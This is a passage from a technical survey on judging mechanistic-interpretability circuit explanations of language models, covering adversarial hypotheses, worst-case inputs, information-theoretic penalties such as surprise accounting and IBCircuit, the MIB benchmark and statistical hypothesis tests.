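Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replaced activations. A circuit's components still receive inputs from outside the circuit, and the test changes those inputs, so a circuit may score well because the changes disrupt it little. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the full model's original signals in both circuits. This corrected the ranking for 96 pairs, including 49 of the 50 from resampling. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of incoming connections was enough. The search allowed up to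 50 attempts per pair, so some corrections may be luck, although each one also had to hold on the held-out prompts. The restored signals may contain information that the circuit couldn't have computed, so restoring them isn't a better way to score circuits. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that a circuit can reproduce every answer without being the model's actual mechanism.

### Letting an adversary add to the hypothesis

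Redwood Research thinks it is probably impossible to find an efficient procedure that rejects every false explanation. It regards explanations as defeasible, meaning that a further argument can overturn one that looked good. It proposes letting an adversary supply that argument in the form of a second hypothesis. The researcher then combines the two hypotheses by permitting a swap only if both permit it. If the score changes considerably, the original hypothesis left out something that matters.

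In the guessing game, the adversary can add that the mode matters. HARD inputs can then be swapped only with other HARD inputs, on which the model always outputs "I don't know". The average therefore falls from 2.625 points to 0.25, the same as the real model's. The table shows the same procedure applied to the other examples.

| Explanation | Original result | The adversary adds | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
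| The heuristic alone | 100% | The inhibitory part | 67% |
| Correct answers in HARD mode | 2.625 points | The mode | 0.25 points |
| XOR model returns the second bit | Loss of 0.5 | The first bit, if the second is 0 | Loss of 0.25 |
| Three of the five voters | 100% | The other two voters | 100% |
| The last number doesn't matter | Error of 2 | Anything about the last number | Error of 2 |

The procedure exposes the first three explanations but not the last two. Adding voters to a majority that already wins doesn't change the outcome, so the adversary can't show that the list of voters is incomplete.

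The last row fails for a different reason. Let $r$ and $d$ be the last numbers in the reference and the draw. The error is $|d - r + 2|$, which equals $d - r + 2$ because $d - r$ is never below −2. The reference and the draw come from the same class and have the same distribution, however finely the adversary divides the inputs. The average of $d - r$ is therefore zero, and the average error is always 2.

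A commenter on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* suggested a stricter version that catches this case by always using the single worst swap the hypothesis permits. If the last number is always replaced with 1, the error is 2 when the reference has a 1 and 4 when it has a −1, so the average error rises to 3. One of the post's authors agreed that using the worst experiment would avoid the cancellation in their examples, but expected the result to be less informative about how wrong a hypothesis is.

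In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a model's weights into many simple pieces and train the split so that only a few pieces matter on any given input. The model must keep its output when any combination of the other pieces is removed, wholly or in part, including combinations an adversary chooses to do the most damage. This rules out explanations that rely on two omissions cancelling. In the example with the heuristic, an adversary could remove only the inhibitory part, and the logit would rise from 3 to 4. They have applied the method to a language model with 67 million parameters.

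Redwood Research's own proposal has a problem with rewritten networks. Researchers often rewrite a network in an equivalent form before testing it, as Chan and colleagues did when they split a head's output into an approximation and an error term. An adversary may want to rewrite it in a way that is incompatible with the original version, and the two hypotheses then can't be combined. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which contributed most of the ideas behind the proposal, had worked on this problem without solving it. Redwood Research also expected that people would by default be unable to understand the explanations that survived such a process.

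### Looking at the worst inputs

A simpler precaution is to keep the hypothesis unchanged and look at the inputs on which it does worst. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024), uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did this with the published circuits for IOI, completing Python documentation, and completing a date range with a later year. For each task, they computed the KL divergence for all one million pairings of 1,000 reference inputs with 1,000 replacement inputs.

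| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

Many of the worst IOI prompts were about giving someone a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts of the model outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. This fits the finding in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* that the object explains some of GPT-2 small's mistakes. In the documentation task, seven of the ten worst pairs shared one replacement input, with a parameter called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the reference input didn't contain it.

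The worst pairs for the third circuit are less informative. They combine a late year such as 94, which allows few valid completions, with a replacement year such as 01, which allows nearly all of them. The full model's outputs on two such inputs differ about as much as they can, so any leakage from the replacement input worsens the score more than it would for other pairs. A worst-case score therefore needs a baseline as much as an average does. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit's top answer matched the model's.

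The test was also harsher than the one originally used on the circuits. In the earlier IOI data, the reference and replacement prompts differed only in their names, but here the object and place could differ too. Some of the large values may come from this broader resampling rule rather than from a flaw in the circuit's explanation of how the model chooses a name.

Sampling can't establish the true maximum, because the worst input may be too rare to turn up. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give this as a reason path patching can miss false hypotheses. But sampling can bound a high percentile. According to uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who draws 1,049 independent pairs can be 95% confident that the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. A similar bound on the 99.9th percentile, with 99.9% confidence and a smaller margin, takes 31,236 pairs.

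Worst-case scores can reveal a mislabelled feature if the data contain even a few inputs on which the two features differ. If there are none, the researcher has to find or write some. Ordinary held-out inputs don't help here, since they usually come from the same template and contain the same correlations, but they do guard against circuits that fit the quirks of the prompts used to find them. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest continuing the test after deployment. If an explanation that worked throughout training stops accounting for a behaviour, the model may be producing the same outputs for a different reason, which is worth investigating even if the outputs look normal.

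### Does an explanation have to be unique?

None of these remedies would necessarily reduce 45,543 explanations to one. That may not matter on the pragmatic view, discussed by Méloux and colleagues, that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict or control the model. Several explanations can meet that standard at once. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

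Those who want a single explanation could pick the simplest, but simplicity didn't settle the choice in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues also doubt that one extra node is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. They see more promise in stricter criteria that require an explanation to justify whatever it leaves out, and in testing each explanation in several ways. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (2023), by Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, gives some support for testing in several ways. They compared three methods and found that each accepts some hypotheses that at least one of the others rejects.

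The comparison with physics holds only if the explanations agree on everything people want to use them for. Any three of the five voters are enough to predict the vote. But someone who removed those three, expecting the behaviour to stop, would find that the other two still produce it.

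## Counting the information an explanation removes and requires

A hypothesis scores 100% whether it names three of the five voters or all five. The score doesn't measure how much information the test destroyed by replacing the other votes, or how much is needed to state the hypothesis. Researchers have proposed ways to count both in bits.

### Cutting a wire

Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying causal influences*, measure how much an edge in a causal graph matters by cutting it. They think of the edge from $X$ to $Y$ as a wire. Whoever cuts it has to feed something into the loose end that leads to $Y$. They use a random value of $X$, drawn with its usual frequencies and independently of everything else. If $Y$ has one other cause, $Z$, the distribution after the cut is

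$$P_{X\to Y}(x,y,z) = P(x,z)\sum_{x'} P(y \mid x', z)\,P(x').$$

The strength of a set of edges $S$ is the KL divergence between the joint distribution of all the variables before the cut and after it:

$$\mathfrak{C}_S = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,P_S).$$

A researcher can estimate this from data by shuffling the recorded values of $X$ before feeding them to $Y$, which is resampling ablation of an edge.

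If $X$ is the only cause of $Y$, the strength equals the mutual information $I(X;Y)$, which is "information gain" in its usual sense. With other causes, mutual information can mislead. It can be positive when there is no edge at all, because $X$ and $Y$ share a cause. Conditioning on $Z$ removes that problem but creates another. If $X$ is a copy of $Z$, then $I(X;Y \mid Z)$ is zero however strongly $Y$ depends on $X$. Janzing and colleagues show how cutting corrects for this:

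$$\mathfrak{C}_{X\to Y} = I(X;Y\mid Z) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Y\mid Z)\,\|\,P_{X\to Y}(Y\mid Z)\big).$$

Their example is a vaccine that works less well in old people, who are also more eager to get it. Cutting the edge from the decision to get vaccinated to infection means handing out the same number of doses at random. Handing them out at random within each age group would preserve the link between age and vaccination and measure only the first term. Similarly, drawing replacement inputs from a pool matched to the reference on $Z$ gives the first term, while drawing them from all inputs gives the sum, so matching never increases the number of bits.

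This measure also differs from most circuit scores by averaging over the replacement draws before it takes the divergence, because the sum over $x'$ is inside the distribution. Circuit scores usually take the divergence for each draw and then average. In the earlier example with two equally common labels, the model gave the right one a probability of 0.99. If we cut the model's output off from its input, the average output is fifty-fifty, and its divergence from the original output is 0.92 bits. If we score each draw separately, half of the draws match the original output and the other half are 6.50 bits away, for an average of 3.25 bits. The difference comes from the penalty for confident mistakes, which also inflated the loss for shuffled labels.

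### Shares that don't add up

Suppose that $Y = X_1 \oplus X_2$, where $\oplus$ means "exclusive or" and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent fair bits. Four triples $(x_1, x_2, y)$ are possible, each with a probability of 1/4. After we cut the edge from $X_1$, $Y$ is a coin toss that has nothing to do with the recorded bits, so all eight triples have a probability of 1/8. The cost is

$$4 \times \tfrac14 \log_2 \frac{1/4}{1/8} = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

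Cutting the edge from $X_2$ also removes 1 bit. Cutting both edges leads to the same eight triples, so it removes 1 bit as well. Each edge accounts for 100% of the information that the two carry together, and their shares add up to 200%.

Janzing and colleagues use a version in which $X_2$ is a copy of $X_1$, so $Y$ is always 0. Each of the three cuts still measures 1 bit, but only if the two loose ends receive separate draws. With a shared draw, $Y$ would stay at 0 and cutting both edges would appear to have no effect, as with the two language-detecting heads. An earlier measure of information flow kept the usual correlations between the loose ends. Janzing and colleagues object that cutting both edges in the chain $X \to Y \to Z$ this way leaves $Y$ and $Z$ correlated even though nothing connects them.

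Cutting more edges can even remove less information. If the copied bit is 0 in 90% of cases, cutting one edge removes 0.47 bits, while cutting both removes 0.29 bits.

Redundancy has the opposite effect. The same work also treats the five voters as an error-correcting code, in which a sender copies one fair bit onto several wires and the receiver takes the majority. With five wires and separate draws, the information required is as follows.

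| Wires cut | Chance that the majority is still right | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 100% | 0 bits |
| 3 | 87.5% | 0.19 bits |
| 4 | 68.75% | 0.54 bits |
| 5 | 50% | 1 bit |

Cutting any one wire alone loses no information, but cutting all five loses 1 bit. Cutting three wires also changes an earlier result. A hypothesis that named only two voters explained 0%, because the other three shared a replacement input and voted as a block. When each of the three gets a separately drawn replacement input, they often split, and the same hypothesis explains 81%.

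This measure has two problems when used inside a network. First, an edge's strength depends only on how its target responds and on what else feeds the target, so it includes information that later components never use. One fair bit copied to ten nodes counts as ten bits of influence. Second, the strength is infinite when one continuous variable determines another exactly, as happens throughout a transformer, so a researcher would have to add noise to the activations or round them. The second problem doesn't arise at the output, because the model produces probabilities for a finite set of tokens there.

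### The most random inputs a hypothesis allows

Causal scrubbing also cuts many connections at once, but the inputs it samples must match on whatever matters under the hypothesis. In a treeified graph with $n$ copies of the input, a scrubbed run uses $n$ inputs, $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Redwood Research proved that their joint distribution has the highest entropy of any in which the values feeding each node of the interpretation occur together as often as they do when the whole interpretation runs on a single input from the dataset.

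The first step of the proof is to show that causal scrubbing satisfies this constraint. The algorithm starts with a random input at the output node and works backwards, each time drawing an input from the same class as the last. Picking a class with its usual frequency and then a random member of it is equivalent to picking a random input, so the input assigned to each node, taken alone, has the same distribution as the dataset. Inputs drawn further upstream produce the same values feeding into the node as that input does, so those values occur together as often as they do in the dataset.

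The next step shows that nothing more random is possible. Imagine a line across the tree, with the output on one side and all the inputs on the other, and consider the values on the edges it crosses. When the line is right next to the output node, the constraint fixes their distribution completely. Now move the line back past one node at a time. Let $y$ be that node's value, $x$ the values that feed it, and $z$ the values on the rest of the line. Because $x$ determines $y$,

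$$H(x,z) = H(y,z) + H(x) - H(y) - I(x;z\mid y).$$

The constraint fixes $H(x)$ and $H(y)$, and the previous step has already made $H(y,z)$ as large as possible. The total is therefore largest when $I(x;z\mid y) = 0$, meaning that $x$ and $z$ are independent given $y$. Causal scrubbing meets this condition because it chooses the new draw using only the class, $y$. Repeating the step until the line reaches the inputs completes the proof. If the number of possible inputs is finite, no other distribution has the same entropy.

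A corollary follows from the same equation. Every time the line passes a node, the entropy rises by $H(x) - H(y)$, which is the information lost at that node. Adding up the steps gives

$$H(x_1,\dots,x_n) = H(\text{output}) + \sum_u \big[H(\text{inputs to } u) - H(\text{value of } u)\big].$$

For example, suppose the input is three fair bits and the label is the exclusive or of the first two. Components A, B and C each read all three bits, and D combines their outputs into an answer. The hypothesis is that A carries the first bit, B carries the second, C doesn't matter, and D computes the exclusive or. The last node checks D's answer against the label. There are four copies of the input, one each for the label, A, B and C.

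| Node | Bits in | Bits out | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check against the label | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Label | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The check's inputs carry 1 bit of information because the label and D's answer always agree in the interpretation. Its output carries 0 bits because the result is always "correct", so it loses 1 bit. The losses add up to 11 bits. Four unrelated inputs would have 12 bits, so the hypothesis removes only 1 bit of randomness, by requiring A's first bit and B's second bit to give the reference label.

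### An entropy budget

That missing bit suggests a way to measure how much a hypothesis restricts resampling. If a single input has entropy $H(x)$, the restriction is

$$R = n\,H(x) - H(x_1,\dots,x_n).$$

Five hypotheses about the same four-copy graph show what it distinguishes.

| Hypothesis | Entropy of the draws | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing matters, and every draw is separate | 12 bits | 0 bits |
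| A carries the first bit and B the second | 11 bits | 1 bit |
| A and B matter, with no claim about what they carry | 6 bits | 6 bits |
| The model as a whole gives the right answer | 5 bits | 7 bits |
| Everything matters | 3 bits | 9 bits |

If the model works as the second row describes, every row except the first scores 100%. The fourth row is the one-node interpretation, which passes causal scrubbing without any claim about the model's interior. This problem is visible in its restriction but not in its score, because the interpretation makes A, B and C run on the same input. A budget of 2 bits would allow the second row and exclude the three below it.

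An automated search would need some limit of this kind. In the generalized version of causal scrubbing, an optimizer chooses the probability of each swap. If it only has to match the model's loss, it can replace every input with itself, as in the last row.

A low restriction isn't evidence that a hypothesis is true. In the guessing game, the false hypothesis that brought in the correct answers required the reference and its replacement to agree on only one bit. The restriction also depends on irrelevant details of the data and the graph. Adding 1,000 unused bits to every input would raise the third row's restriction from 6 bits to 2,006 and leave the second row's at 1 bit. Splitting A into two identical parts would add a copy of the input and another bit of restriction, because the two copies would have to agree. Any budget would therefore have to apply to one fixed graph and dataset.

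### Surprise accounting

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* is about the information needed to state an explanation. ARC had supported work on proving how accurate a small network is. The tightest proof checks every input, while shorter proofs use the network's structure but give looser guarantees. ARC doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks, because a proof has to bound every possible interaction between the network's parts, including incidental ones.

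ARC's alternative is a heuristic explanation, which treats things as unrelated until someone points out a connection. People reason like this when they say that a tenth of the digits of π should be zeros. Nobody has proved it, but it's the best guess if the digits have no relevant pattern. To judge such explanations, ARC adds up two quantities:

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

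The surprise of the explanation is the number of free choices it contains, measured in bits. The other term measures how unlikely the behaviour still is once we accept the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The two halves of the circuit read the same inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The wiring looks random, but the output is TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations. If each output were a coin toss, this result would carry 256 bits of surprise.

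The simplest observation is that the final gate is an OR. Stating this takes 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise is $256 \log_2(1/0.75) = 106.25$ bits.

Next, ARC compares the NOT gates in the two halves. In the leftmost layer, wherever one half has a NOT gate, the other doesn't. In all later layers the two halves match. This pattern covers 15 pairs of positions and takes 15 bits to state. It makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than they would by chance. Their correlation at the final gate is −0.125, which raises the probability of TRUE to 0.78125.

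Finally, wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR gate. Stating this for the seven pairs takes 7 bits and completes the explanation. Each half is the negation of the other, and a statement combined by OR with its negation is always true.

| Explanation | Bits to state it | Bits remaining | Total | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 | 0% |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 | 58% |
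| The same, plus the NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 | 64% |
| The same, plus the AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 | 100% |

The last column applies the usual formula to the remaining bits. It rises by six points between the second and third rows, but stating the pattern takes 15 more bits, which cancels nearly all of the gain. A list of all 256 outputs would score 100%, even though it saves nothing over having no explanation. ARC doesn't rule out such lists. A lookup table is good enough if a network has simply memorized some facts and no explanation has a lower total.

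ARC thinks the circuit has no shorter explanation, because it built the circuit by choosing one half at random and negating it. More generally, it suggests comparing an explanation's total with the amount of optimization that produced the behaviour. Someone who generated circuits at random would need about $2^{23}$, or 8.4 million, attempts to find these 23 bits of structure. If the total is about equal to the amount of selection in the process that made a network, there is no reason to expect a better explanation.

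The total depends on how many cases we count. If we had tried only ten inputs, the total would be 10 bits with no explanation and still 23 bits with the complete explanation. Nobody can enumerate a language model's inputs, so the sample size determines how much detail is worthwhile.

Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) gives a heuristic explanation of a small trained network that returns the largest of $k$ whole numbers. According to ARC, the explanation's estimates are much closer to the network's true accuracy than the lower bounds from the proofs. Wu found it confusing to separate the explanation from the procedure that turns it into an estimate, and treated the two as one. This makes the bits hard to count, since information can be in either part. ARC's *AlgZoo*, a later set of tiny networks for researchers to explain, uses surprise accounting to test for full understanding, but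 for practical purposes ARC uses the mean squared error of its estimates.

### Three prices for a scrubbing hypothesis

One researcher has proposed using surprise accounting to judge causal scrubbing hypotheses. The remaining surprise would be the scrubbed model's loss. The surprise of the hypothesis is harder to define, and the researcher considers description length, information gain and amount of computation.

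Description length is the number of bits needed to write the hypothesis down. For path patching with a single shared replacement input, it can simply be the number of important paths. If the hypothesis also specifies which unimportant paths share a replacement input, the length depends on how one encodes the groups.

Information gain instead compares the draws that a hypothesis allows with a default in which every path gets its own random input. With $T$ paths and a dataset of $N$ equally likely inputs, the default chooses among $N^T$ combinations. If the hypothesis leaves $m$ separate groups of paths to resample, $N^m$ combinations remain, and the price is

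$$(T - m)\log_2 N.$$

For hypotheses about what components represent, the number of permitted combinations replaces $N^m$. This is the same as the restriction $R$, and it gives the same figures for the five hypotheses above.

Suppose the two-layer network with four paths has 1,024 possible inputs, so each draw carries 10 bits. A hypothesis with three important paths requires 30 bits. The claim that no path matters also requires 30 bits if all four paths share a replacement input, because there is then only one group to resample. The choice between shared and separate draws is a matter of convention in path patching and causal scrubbing, but here it is a claim that changes the number of bits required. Measured by description length, naming the three paths takes about 3 bits.

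The two definitions agree on ARC's circuit. Each pair of gates has four equally likely combinations before anyone notices the pattern and two afterwards, so each pair counts as 1 bit under both definitions. They disagree in causal scrubbing, because the description is counted once for the entire dataset, while the formula for information gain counts the restriction on every input.

Oddly, this accounting can rank a true claim below no explanation at all. Suppose the three-bit model gives the right answer a probability of 0.99. Its loss is 0.014 bits, compared with 3.33 bits under the hypothesis that nothing matters. The hypothesis about what A and B carry has a total surprise of 1.01 bits per input, the lowest in the table. But the true claim that A and B matter has a total of 6.01 bits, which is higher than the total for no explanation. One could defend this ranking on the grounds that merely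 locating a behaviour doesn't explain much. Still, most published circuits make claims of that kind, and with a million inputs each important path would require about 20 bits.

The third definition is meant to stop people from hiding information in the estimation procedure. For ARC's circuit, the procedure could offer just one choice, whether to run the circuit on every input. Choosing "yes" takes 1 bit and leaves no surprise, so the total is 1 bit instead of 23. Counting the computation used exposes this trick. Causal scrubbing takes a lot of computation, but about the same amount to test each hypothesis, so this count is more useful for comparing methods than for comparing hypotheses.

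The researcher who proposed this approach tried several times to derive information gain from description length, but failed, and remained sceptical and "very confused" about whether information gain is a reasonable penalty. None of the three definitions would show that the earlier hypothesis, which named only a heuristic, was incomplete, because adding the second mechanism and the inhibitory circuit would increase the penalty without improving the match. The omission matters if the explanation is supposed to flag inputs that the model handles in an unusual way. On a new input, a different component might take over from the second mechanism, and an explanation that omitted that mechanism would miss the change.

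### IBCircuit: trading information for compression

Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *IBCircuit*, make the trade-off part of the search for a circuit. They borrow the information bottleneck, a method for compressing data while keeping whatever helps to predict a target. With $Y$ as the full model's output, $G$ as the full model and $C$ as the circuit, the search minimizes

$$-I(Y;C) + \beta\, I(G;C).$$

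The first term rewards a circuit for carrying information about the output, and the second penalizes it for carrying information about the rest of the model. A larger $\beta$ gives a smaller circuit.

To make this something gradient descent can work on, they put a gate on every component or edge. A gate with setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, mixes the original activation $h$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

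$$\hat h = \lambda h + (1-\lambda)\,\epsilon.$$

The noise has the same mean and variance as the component's activations on a batch of prompts. Training adjusts all the gates together, which should help with components that only matter in combination. Afterwards, the researchers keep the components with the highest gate settings and discard the rest.

Neither mutual information can be computed exactly, so the training objective uses bounds. For a single activation with Gaussian noise, the bound on the information that gets through the gate works out at an average of

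$$-\ln(1-\lambda) - \lambda(1-\lambda) \text{ nats}.$$

This quantity is zero for a closed gate, 0.64 bits at $\lambda = 0.5$ and 3.19 bits at $\lambda = 0.9$, and it goes to infinity as the gate opens fully. It helps to rank components during training but can't measure the information in the finished circuit, where all gates are fully open. Janzing and colleagues' measure becomes infinite for the same reason.

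For the other term, Bian and colleagues minimize the average KL divergence between the outputs of the full model and the noisy one. Their stated lower bound on $I(Y;C)$ is never above zero, so it doesn't show how many bits the circuit retains. The bound becomes informative if we add back a constant, the entropy of the model's outputs across the whole task:

$$I(Y;C) \;\ge\; I(X;Y) - \text{average KL divergence}.$$

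The right-hand side is the gain over a forecast that ignores the input $X$, using the model's own outputs as labels. Training the gates therefore maximizes the kind of information gain used to score circuits, minus a penalty for what the gates let through.

Bian and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2 small with two tasks, IOI and completing a date range with a later year. They first checked how well it recovers the heads in the published circuits. The method did better than three other methods on IOI, but worse than ACDC on the date task. They suggest that the date task is harder because many different years are correct.

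IBCircuit worked better when selecting edges than when selecting heads. For any given number of edges, its IOI circuits had a lower KL divergence than those from ACDC and EAP, and it also did better on the dates. With heads, it did worse than ACDC on small circuits for the dates. On IOI, other methods had larger logit differences once the circuits contained more than 90 heads, although IBCircuit's was still around 4. Bian and colleagues count a larger logit difference as better, but the full model's average in Wang and colleagues' tests was only 3.56, so a larger value may only mean that the circuit overshoots the full model by more.

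Another experiment used GPT-2 XL, which has about 2.2 million edges in this graph. IBCircuit's circuits had a larger logit difference than EAP's when both kept between 30,000 and 70,000 edges.

One advertised advantage is that the search doesn't need specially designed replacement prompts, but the noise still depends on the prompts in the batch. In the earlier example of a head that writes 5 or 3 on IOI prompts, the noise would centre on 4, which hides which name is right but preserves the signal that a name comes next. The search can therefore miss components that supply what all the prompts have in common. Each gate also adds its own noise, which breaks correlations between components as separate draws do. The final evaluation did use designed prompts, with random names for IOI and a start year ending in 01 for the dates.

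The evidence that the compression term helps is mixed. On IOI, removing it made the method only slightly worse at recovering the published heads, while removing the KL term made it much worse. On the dates, Bian and colleagues replaced the compression term with a simpler penalty on the number of open gates. The simpler penalty gave similar results for circuits of fewer than 20 heads and clearly worse results for larger ones, so counting information seems to have some advantage over counting components there.

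## Comparing scores across circuits of different size and origin

Surprise accounting penalizes an explanation for everything it includes, but most circuit scores have no such penalty. A circuit that contains the whole network scores 100%, and a large random subset may also score well. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) selected the most important 70% of the heads and MLPs in Gemma-2 2B for the IOI task. The logit difference of this circuit was only 1.2 times that of a random 70%.

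A random subset's score depends on how many particular parts the behaviour needs. If it needs ten particular edges, a random half of the network's edges contains all ten about once in a thousand draws, while a random 99% contains them about nine times in ten. A score of 90% from half the edges could therefore be much stronger evidence than 95% from nearly all of them. Researchers can address this by comparing only circuits of equal size, as Geng and colleagues did, or by scoring each method at many sizes.

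### Scoring a method over ten circuit sizes

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or *MIB*, takes the second approach. A method gives every edge an importance score, and the researchers build circuits with at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the edges. For each circuit they compute the normalised faithfulness $F$ defined earlier, using the logit difference between the right answer for the reference input and the right answer for the replacement input. If $F(k)$ is the score of the circuit with a share $k$ of the edges, the two summary measures are

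$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 F(k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - F(k)|\,dk.$$

The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average faithfulness over all circuit sizes, and higher is better. It rewards finding the parts that help the model reach the right answer. The integrated circuit–model distance (CMD) is the average distance from the full model, and 0 is best. It penalises circuits that score above the full model as well as those that score below it, so a method also has to find the parts that make the right answer less likely. *MIB* recommends CPR for finding what promotes a behaviour and CMD for explaining everything the model does to produce it.

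If no circuit overshoots the full model, the two measures add up to 1 and rank methods identically. In general,

$$\mathrm{CMD} = 1 - \mathrm{CPR} + 2A,$$

where $A$ is the area between the curve and 1 wherever the curve is above 1. A method whose circuits score 50% over half of the range and 150% over the other half has a perfect-looking CPR of 1 and a poor CMD of 0.5.

Comparing methods also requires a common unit of size. *MIB* counts a node as all of its outgoing edges, and one of the $d$ numbers in a component's output as $1/d$ of those edges. Methods that select whole nodes do badly on this scale because each node adds many edges to the circuit's size.

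The benchmark's four tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the ARC science questions. It uses four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Researchers upload their circuits for scoring on private test data, which for IOI contains new names and objects. The table gives some of the results from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, which reports on a competition built on the benchmark. All columns except the last show CMD.

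| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Colours, Qwen-2.5 | Colours, Llama-3.1 | ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1 | CPR: IOI, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 1.20 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 1.85 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 1.82 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | – | – | 2.43 |
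| Sign filter | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 | – | 1.89 |

EAP estimates the effect of patching an edge from a single gradient. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the two inputs, varying either the model's input or its internal activations. In the original benchmark, the version that varies the input had the best average on both measures. The last two rows are competition entries. The hybrid ensemble averages the scores of four methods, and the sign filter drops edges whose estimated effect switches between helpful and harmful when the data are resampled.

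According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, the sign filter did especially well on CMD and the ensemble had the strongest CPR. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), which presents the ensemble, reports that it had the best overall results on both measures. The ensemble does have a lower average CMD than the sign filter where it has scores, but those scores cover only three of the benchmark's eleven combinations of task and model.

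Two later methods have been competitive. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) applied the RelP method to Llama-3.1. Compared with the original benchmark results, its CMD was the best on three tasks and the second best on the other two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports scores comparable to EAP's and EAP-IG's on three tasks.

The first and last columns of the table can't describe the same circuits. If the average faithfulness is 1.85, the average distance from 1 is at least 0.85, not 0.03. A method's two scores must therefore come from different selections of edges, so they describe different explanations. One selection probably keeps only the helpful edges, while the other keeps all edges with a large effect in either direction.

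Small circuits also contribute very little to the score. *MIB* joins the ten points with straight lines, so the circuits with at most 1% of the edges account for about 1.4% of the total. A method whose circuits all scored 0% up to that size and 100% beyond it would have a CMD of 0.014, which would be among the best in the table. The small differences between the leading methods are therefore weak evidence about the compact circuits that people hope to understand.

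In the random row, circuits had CMDs between 0.68 and 0.75 on the language models. The CMD is 0.75 if every circuit with up to half of the edges scores 0% and the whole network scores 100%. Even a random half of the edges therefore recovered little or nothing, unlike the random 70% of Gemma's nodes.

A good CMD doesn't guarantee that a method finds the right edges. *MIB* includes a small model trained to perform IOI with a known circuit, and measures how well each method ranks the circuit's edges above the others. A random ranking would average 0.5. Patching every edge exactly had the best CMD for IOI on GPT-2, at 0.02, but scored only 0.28 on the model with the known circuit, against 0.81 for the best version of EAP-IG. The researchers used fewer examples for exact patching because it is slow. They also point out that exact patching tests each edge separately, which may not predict the effect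 of ablating many edges together.

### Could chance have done as well?

The same question applies to each published circuit individually. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned it into statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. They started with three properties of an ideal circuit: it preserves the model's behaviour, removing it destroys that behaviour, and it contains nothing superfluous.

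The equivalence test checks the first property. It compares the circuit with the full model on each prompt and records which does better at the task. If they are equivalent, each should win about half the time, and the test allows the circuit's chance of winning to differ from one half by up to 0.1. Because the test ignores margins, a circuit that does very slightly worse on every prompt fails, while one that wins by a lot on half of the prompts and loses by a lot on the rest passes.

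To test independence, the researcher removes the circuit and runs the rest of the model. If the circuit contained everything relevant, the performance of the rest on a prompt should be statistically unrelated to the full model's. Backup components, such as the heads that take over in the IOI circuit, could make a circuit fail this test.

The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges. The effect of removing an edge $e$ from a circuit $C$ is

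$$\delta(e, C) = \mathbb{E}\,\big|s(C(x), y) - s(C_{-e}(x), y)\big|,$$

where $s$ is the score on the task and $C_{-e}$ is the circuit without the edge. To find out how large this effect would be for a useless edge, Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit and then remove one of its new edges. They repeat this many times. An edge of the original circuit is unnecessary if removing it changes no more than removing the random additions usually does.

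The tests covered two circuits compiled from programs and four that researchers had found in trained models. The compiled circuits behaved as an ideal circuit should. The induction circuit passed two of the three tests, and the Python documentation circuit passed the minimality test. The summary of results lists no passes for the IOI circuit or the circuit that completes a date range. Removing 20% of the edges from two of the four circuits found in trained models had little effect on how well those circuits matched the model.

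All three tests take the ideal property as the null hypothesis, so passing means only that the test detected no violation. A poor circuit can pass the equivalence or independence test when there are few prompts, and almost any real circuit would probably fail one of them if there were enough.

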